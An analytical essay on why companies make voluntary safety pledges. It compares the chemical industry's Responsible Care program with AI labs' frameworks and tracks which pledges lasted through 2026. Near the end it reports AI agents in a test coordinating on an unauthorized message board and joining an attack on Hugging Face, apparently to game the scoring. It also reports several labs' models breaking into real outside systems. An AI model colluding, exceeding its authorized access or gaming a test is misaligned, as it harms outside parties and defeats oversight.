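The oldest of the AI companies' safety frameworks is just over three years old, a short record to judge by. American chemical companies have made joint safety promises since 1989, so researchers have had time to find out why the companies made them and whether they kept them.

### Why a profit-seeking company would bind itself

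A company may voluntarily do what is already profitable. Pollution is often a sign of waste in production, so a factory that cuts pollution may also cut waste. The economist Thomas Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, listed this among the explanations for the spread of voluntary environmental programs, though he thought the sudden change to cooperation looked "strange, if not downright suspicious". The same explanation fits some of the AI pledges, such as the pledge to guard model weights, which are a lab's most valuable property.

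Lyon had already helped develop a less flattering explanation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argued that companies restrain themselves so that the public won't bother to demand a law. The argument has three steps:

1. A company decides how much to clean up on its own.
2. The public looks at the result and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, because people have to learn about the problem, organize and lobby.
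3. If the public campaigns, the company ends up with a legal standard. If not, it does only what it chose in the first step.

The company can foresee the later steps, so it looks for the smallest voluntary effort that would make a campaign not worthwhile. Maxwell and colleagues compare this to a business deterring a rival from entering its market, which it normally does by making sure the rival would lose money. Here the company instead makes its opponents better off, so they have less to gain from campaigning.

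Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would require 10 units of safety work. Each unit costs the company $1 million and is worth $2 million to the public, and a successful campaign for the law costs the public $6 million. If the company volunteers 6 units, the law would add 4 more, worth $8 million, so the public campaigns and the company has to do all 10. If it volunteers 7, the law would add only 3 more, worth $6 million. That equals the cost of campaigning, so the public doesn't campaign, and the company spends $7 million instead of $10 million.

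The company's best choice depends on how expensive it is to campaign:

| Cost of a campaign | Units the company volunteers | What it saves compared with the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million or more | 0 | $10 million, though no law was coming |
| $12 million | 4 | $6 million |
| $6 million | 7 | $3 million |
| $2 million | 9 | $1 million |

A surge of attention makes campaigning easier because people have already heard of the problem and some have organized. This should lead companies to pledge more during a surge and less after it ends.

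The public isn't necessarily worse off. With 7 voluntary units it gets $14 million of benefit, the same as it would have had left from a $20 million law after paying for the campaign. But the company in this example does the work before the public decides whether to campaign, while in most of their 2023 pledges the AI companies promised to do work later. If an announcement is enough to keep people from campaigning, a company can announce 7 units and deliver 2.

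Maxwell and colleagues tested the first half of their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when membership grew. This supports the theory, but membership is a loose measure of that threat. People who join conservation groups may also boycott products, sue polluters or work in the factories, so the companies could have been responding to something other than the threat of regulation.

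A later paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, models self-regulation as saving administrative costs but causing delays. Delay probably does more harm in AI than in most industries. A chemical plant changes little in two years, but an AI law that arrives two years late applies to much stronger systems than the ones that prompted it.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

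In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore suffer for a competitor's accident, so it had reason to want the competitor bound by rules too. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe.

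The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The program had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. Members had to reduce waste continuously, for example, but could decide by how much. In principle a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the form, and nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

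In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used government records for 1987 to 1996 to compare members with the rest of the industry. They had data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

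Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were companies that polluted more than others of their size and type, perhaps because they had the most to gain from looking respectable. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their part of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have appeared to improve more slowly because they reported their emissions more fully or had already made the easy reductions. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make its members clean up faster.

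Meanwhile, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later said that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). So public pressure may lead an industry both to make promises and to behave better, even if the promises themselves change nothing. Similarly, an AI lab that tests its models more thoroughly than it did in 2022 is not necessarily doing so because it signed a pledge.

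King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with the operators of American nuclear power plants, whose industry body is widely credited with making the plants safer. There were fewer operators, and regulation limited competition between them. Most importantly, the industry body could turn to a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company is doing and have no stake in excusing it.

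The Duke Chronicle reported that by 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program that outsiders verified. King has since written in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. If that is right, the industry strengthened its program after outsiders had used public data to show that it wasn't working.

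### Whether pledges reduce the demand for laws

Responsible Care shows how little a pledge can change a company's behavior, but not whether it affects support for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told participants about voluntary environmental programs, then measured how much regulation the participants wanted. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

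The activists and officials reacted in the same way as the voters, even though they should be harder to reassure. Malhotra has explained that companies use the strategy to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so burdensome regulation is unnecessary (Stanford GSB, 2019). However, these experiments measured attitudes to environmental rules, and an official who wants a law slightly less may still vote for it.

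The finding gives some support to the critics who feared in 2023 that responsible scaling policies would replace legislation. It also suggests that they should have worried more about the White House commitments. These were milder than Anthropic's policy, but they covered nearly all the leading American developers rather than one company, so by Malhotra and colleagues' results they should have done more to reduce the demand for law. But the officials who negotiated them did not seem reassured, since they were preparing an executive order at the same time.

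### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had committed to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. These results are compatible because a company that volunteers without being threatened is more likely to mean it, and frequent inspections give it a reason to keep its commitment.

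Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so a pledge is least likely to improve the companies that most need it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of an organization's own sense of what is right but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

OpenAI's promise of compute for superalignment fits the second result poorly, since no official seems to have demanded it and the team still got less than it was promised. But nobody outside OpenAI could inspect how it divided its chips, so the first condition was not met.

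Only one of these studies is about AI, and it is theoretical. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing to build a powerful system. In each round, a team either takes precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster. The winner gets a large prize, but a team that skips precautions may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy has done best.

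In the paper's main example, skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast. If the chance of disaster is above about 78%, teams learn to take precautions without any rules. Between about 33% and 78%, they come to skip precautions even though they would all earn more by taking them. Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to take precautions, and the promise holds only if both agree. An opponent or an outside institution can slow down a team that breaks the promise, but a team that never promised goes unpunished.

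The promises work well when punishment is effective. In the lower part of the dangerous range, the most successful teams promise to be careful, race if the other team refuses to promise, and punish teams that break their promise. When punishment hurts the punisher as much as the team being punished, some teams make the promise and break it. Being careful regardless of what other teams do succeeds only when the risk is high. Anthropic's first policy was closest to this last strategy, because it included a promise to pause even if ordinary competitors carried on.

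Only the decision to join is voluntary in what Han and colleagues call voluntary commitments. Real AI companies have no accepted way to slow a competitor that breaks its word, and King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties members of an industry can impose on each other. The model also includes only the developers. When the chance of disaster is below 33%, it treats skipping precautions as best for society because it counts only the reckless team's lost winnings. Ignoring other losses may be reasonable for a failed product, but not for a catastrophe that kills people outside the company.

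### What the findings predict for AI companies

If AI companies made their pledges to avoid a law, we would expect them to have promised less than the law was likely to require. The White House commitments fit this explanation well, since the threat of an American law was weak and the companies promised little that they weren't already doing. Anthropic's promise to pause fits badly, because it went further than the California bill of the time.

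The studies also predict that companies will keep promises unevenly when nobody can both check their compliance and punish violations. METR can examine Anthropic's risk reports but can't impose a penalty. California can fine the company, but the maximum fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, and the company writes the framework that the state enforces. Neither has power close to that of the nuclear regulator, which could shut down a plant.

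Safeguards that a lab has built should outlast its promises to pause. A factory that has paid for a filter will probably keep using it after the campaign ends, because it has already spent most of the money. A company that has promised to stop work in the future has spent nothing yet, and it avoids the whole expense by withdrawing the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept its classifiers, although classifiers also cost money to run.

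The comparison with other industries has serious weaknesses. King and Lenox could compare about 1,500 companies, but only about a dozen AI companies have frameworks, which is too few to separate the effect of a pledge from other differences between the companies that signed and those that didn't. A small group should find it easier to cooperate, because members can watch each other and one of them may gain enough to contribute more than its share. In size, the AI companies are more like the nuclear operators than the chemical industry, but they are racing each other in a way that the nuclear operators, who hardly competed, were not.

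The theory of pre-emption also assumes that companies want as little regulation as possible. Amodei and Altman both asked for more, although OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European rules. A founder might publish the same voluntary policy as a prototype for a law or as a way to prevent one. California's later law on frontier AI counts against complete pre-emption, but it enforces whatever policy a company has written, which is milder than setting the standard for the company.

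The largest difference between the chemical industry's pledges and the AI companies' is the kind of harm they address. The chemical industry made its promises after the Bhopal disaster, and its factories had to report their emissions every year, so King and Lenox could show that the program wasn't working. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. The AI frameworks mostly concern catastrophes that have never happened, so no annual figure would show that a company was falling behind. The public can't easily judge how much a law would add to what the companies already do, and a company can go for years without finding out whether its safeguards would have been enough.

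## Which pledges lasted, and whether the pressure had faded

By December 2026 the AI companies had kept some of their safety pledges, but they had weakened or dropped most of the strict ones.

| Pledge | Made | Outcome | Date of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: help a safer project that is close to AGI | April 2018 | Left out of its new principles | 2026 |
| Google: build no AI weapons | June 2018 | Removed | February 2025 |
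| OpenAI: release GPT-2 in stages | 2019 | Kept | Finished November 2019 |
| OpenAI: 20% of compute for superalignment | July 2023 | Never delivered to the team, later reworded | Team closed May 2024 |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Partly kept; testing and reporting partly turned into law | 2025 to 2026 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Loosened, then removed | October 2024, February 2026 |
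| Anthropic: define ASL-4 in advance | September 2023 | Removed | March 2025 |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | September 2023 | Security standard loosened, then delivered | May 2025 |
| Four developers: let governments test models before release | November 2023 | Three had not given British testers access | As of April 2024 |
| OpenAI: release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards | December 2023 | Loosened | April 2025 |
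| Google: put work on hold, or add protocols, after an alarm | May 2024 | Loosened, then removed | February 2025, September 2025 |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | May 2024 | Kept by 10 of the 16 original signatories; partly turned into law | 2025 to 2026 |
| xAI: thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Early 2025 | Removed | August 2025 |
| Microsoft and G42: halt development if risks are too high | Early 2025 | Still in place in December 2025 | None |
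| OpenAI: halt development of a Critical model | April 2025 | Followed only in part | August 2026 |
| Meta: stop developing a model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | Early 2025 | Loosened, according to outside reviewers | April 2026 |

Companies were most likely to keep pledges to produce something, such as a document, a staged release or a set of classifiers, and least likely to keep pledges to stop.

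Public concern, public attention and government demands moved in different directions after 2023. This complicates the usual explanation, which is that the companies made these promises under pressure in 2023 and went back on them once the pressure faded.

### Public concern

General concern about AI hardly changed after the summer of 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in Pew Research Center's annual surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Over the same three years, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

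The public became less worried in 2024 that AI would end the human race, but concern had risen again by June 2025. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about this, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023), and 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. According to YouGov (2025), it was still 37% in March 2025 but had returned to 43% by June. The polls from late 2024 and June 2025 had only about 1,100 respondents each, but a fall of ten points is probably too large to be chance.

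The fear also became more partisan. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. So the administration's voters were no more afraid of extinction than they had been under Biden. But 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, as did 66% of all respondents, in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The overall figure had risen six points since December 2025.

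Few people vote on AI risk. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but just 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Politicians and companies can ignore a belief like that with little consequence.

### Public attention

Measures of attention after 2023 are less complete than the polls. The count of news articles, which rose sixfold after ChatGPT's release, ends in mid-2023, so it can't show whether coverage later fell.

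Internet search data suggest that the public never showed much active interest, so there was little to fade. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Search data usually show interest relative to a peak, so "near zero" may only mean low compared with that August.

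Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and warnings about extinction had the least, in every demographic group. The researchers want to build a public movement for AI regulation, so they have a stake in learning which messages work, but no obvious reason to prefer this result. They argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly decide policy. If so, officials, researchers and the labs always decided how to handle the catastrophic risks in the companies' frameworks, even in 2023.

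Businesses became much more attentive to AI risk. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which tracks companies' annual reports, the share mentioning AI as a risk tripled from 9.8% to 30.4% in 2024 and reached 41.2% in 2025. Annual reports lag behind events, and a company that starts using AI has more reason to mention its risks, so these figures are a poor substitute for a count of press coverage. Still, the increase suggests that not everyone lost interest after 2023.

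### Government pressure

The pressure in Washington faded quickly. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Before the inauguration, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest, and that she expected compliance and safety to lose priority. IBM, which had signed the White House commitments, told FedScoop that it would argue against mandatory outside audits and "discussions of existential risk that aren't grounded in science or reality".

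At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

The administration and its allies in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans the following spring, more opposed federal blocking of state laws (40%) than supported it (31%), and 75% wanted more regulation of AI.

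Meanwhile, other governments were asking more of AI companies. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, California's governor signed SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. So companies kept writing frameworks after the federal government had lost interest, although some of the updates loosened earlier promises.

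### Which explanation fits the dates

| Year | More concerned than excited | Worried about extinction | Federal government | Pledges weakened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November | Asks for pledges, then issues an order | OpenAI's compute promise, probably |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% around the start of December | Order still in force | OpenAI closes the superalignment team; Anthropic broadens its exception for rivals |
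| 2025 | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June | Revokes the order; tries to block state laws | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI loosen or remove promises |
| 2026 | 52% | Up sharply among liberals since 2023 | Opposes a slowdown; investigates incidents | Anthropic removes its promise to pause; Meta loosens its framework |

Public concern matches these dates least well. General concern about AI stayed flat throughout. Fear of extinction was low when Anthropic loosened its policy in October 2024 and when Google and OpenAI loosened theirs in early 2025, but that fear had recovered well before Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which was the largest single retreat by any company.

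The change of government fits much better. Five of the changes in the first table happened between February and May 2025, within four months of Trump's inauguration. They involved three companies and subjects as different as weapons and the theft of model weights, which is roughly what one would expect if a shared source of pressure had disappeared.

Competition also increased on inauguration day, which complicates this explanation. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model and whose weights anyone could download. The timing alone is therefore not enough to separate DeepSeek's effect from Trump's.

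The companies' wording helps to separate the explanations. Anthropic broadened its exception for careless competitors in October 2024, Google wrote in February 2025 that its protocols might depend on what others adopted, and OpenAI added its clause on rivals that April. Anthropic's change came three weeks before the election, when Biden's order was still in force. California's governor had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, about two weeks before the change, which could support the government explanation, but a company is unlikely to rewrite such a long policy in two weeks.

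Rivalry alone doesn't explain the change either, because the labs were already competing hard when they made the promises. By 2025 the promises had also become more burdensome, and OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened rules shortly before those rules would have started to restrict them. The best explanation is that companies loosened their promises when keeping them was about to impose a burden that competitors would not share. The loss of federal pressure made this worse, because a law binding every American lab became less likely. Google's removal of its weapons pledge is an exception, because no capability threshold was involved. The growing military market and the new administration explain it better.

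Two failures came too early for fading pressure to explain them. Microsoft gained a veto over an OpenAI merger in 2019, and the superalignment team was probably short of compute in the second half of 2023. Commercial rivalry can explain both, since OpenAI needed investment and wanted chips for its products.

### What the new laws require

Some of what the companies promised voluntarily is now law. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code.

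SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use, how they secure model weights and who inside the company ensures that staff follow the rules. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and they may not punish employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

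New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

The European code of practice is formally voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show it complies with the binding AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed, so it must now give European regulators the kind of framework it never published after Seoul.

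| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Give to regulators and follow; publish a summary if needed |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
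| Stopping | Only if the company's framework requires it | Only if the company's framework requires it | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these rules requires the halt that Anthropic once promised. The European code comes closest, because signatories may not keep developing or selling a model whose systemic risks they consider unacceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

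Under SB 53 a company can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had put its promise to pause in the framework that California enforces, the state could have fined it for breaking the promise but not for deleting it. But Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate documents to meet the legal requirements, so a stricter promise in a company's better-known policy may have no legal force under these laws. Regulators could still treat a false promise as deception.

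In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged frontier labs' voluntary commitments to be the weakest in design. For Rost, an organization is accountable when outsiders can see what it does and a competent body can make it justify itself and impose consequences. Voluntary pledges mostly gave outsiders a partial view of what the companies did. The new laws add a body that can impose consequences, but under the American laws that body mainly judges companies by rules the companies wrote themselves.

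Enforcement has barely begun, and there is no sign that any company has paid a fine under these laws. An early test of SB 53, the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, rather than from the state. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts the companies' internal tests outside the AI Act. If they are right, the code would not cover the activity that caused the year's most serious incidents.

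### What happened when attention returned in 2026

The second half of 2026 is another test of the fading-pressure explanation. If companies weaken pledges when attention falls, they might be expected to restore them when it rises.

Attention returned after a series of hacking incidents, starting with the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic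 judged that they had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also broken into real companies' systems.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call.

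Polls from that autumn show a worried public. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. The survival question is milder than YouGov's question about the end of the human race, so comparing the two polls doesn't show how much fear had grown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so the worry gave neither one a clear advantage.

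There is no sign that any company restored a pledge it had dropped. When Anthropic held back models in November, it did not put the promise to pause back into its policy. If OpenAI extends its framework to training as planned, that would be a new promise rather than a restored one. Both companies were more willing to pause than to say in advance what would make them pause again.

They asked for laws instead. In November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators working inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Similar requests had come before the incidents. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, and in February 2026, on the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it set itself the goal of designing a "regulatory ladder" of rules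 that become stricter as the risks increase.

Employees had changed their approach more than their leaders had. In 2018 Google's employees asked the company to promise not to build weapons, and largely got what they wanted. The employees who signed the 2026 letter appealed to the government instead. They may have stopped trusting companies' promises, or they may have thought that no lab could slow down alone. Karnofsky had used the latter argument to defend dropping Anthropic's pause.

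David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to protect established firms. That is a fair worry about outside testing. But a compulsory wait after building a much stronger model would mainly affect the leading companies, so it would be an odd request from one of them if it only wanted to hold back competitors.

In 2023 the White House asked for promises and got a joint pledge. In 2026 Trump argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, but to investigate possible violations of consumer protection law, not to obtain new commitments. The public was at least as worried as in 2023, and had better reasons to be because of the companies'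 own models, yet no joint pledge followed.

This supports the view that the official request, rather than public worry alone, produced the White House commitments. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2026 the companies knew how burdensome a promise could become, and some of what they had promised in 2023 was already law. Also, less than five months had passed since the employees' letter, while Anthropic's first policy came almost ten months after ChatGPT's release.
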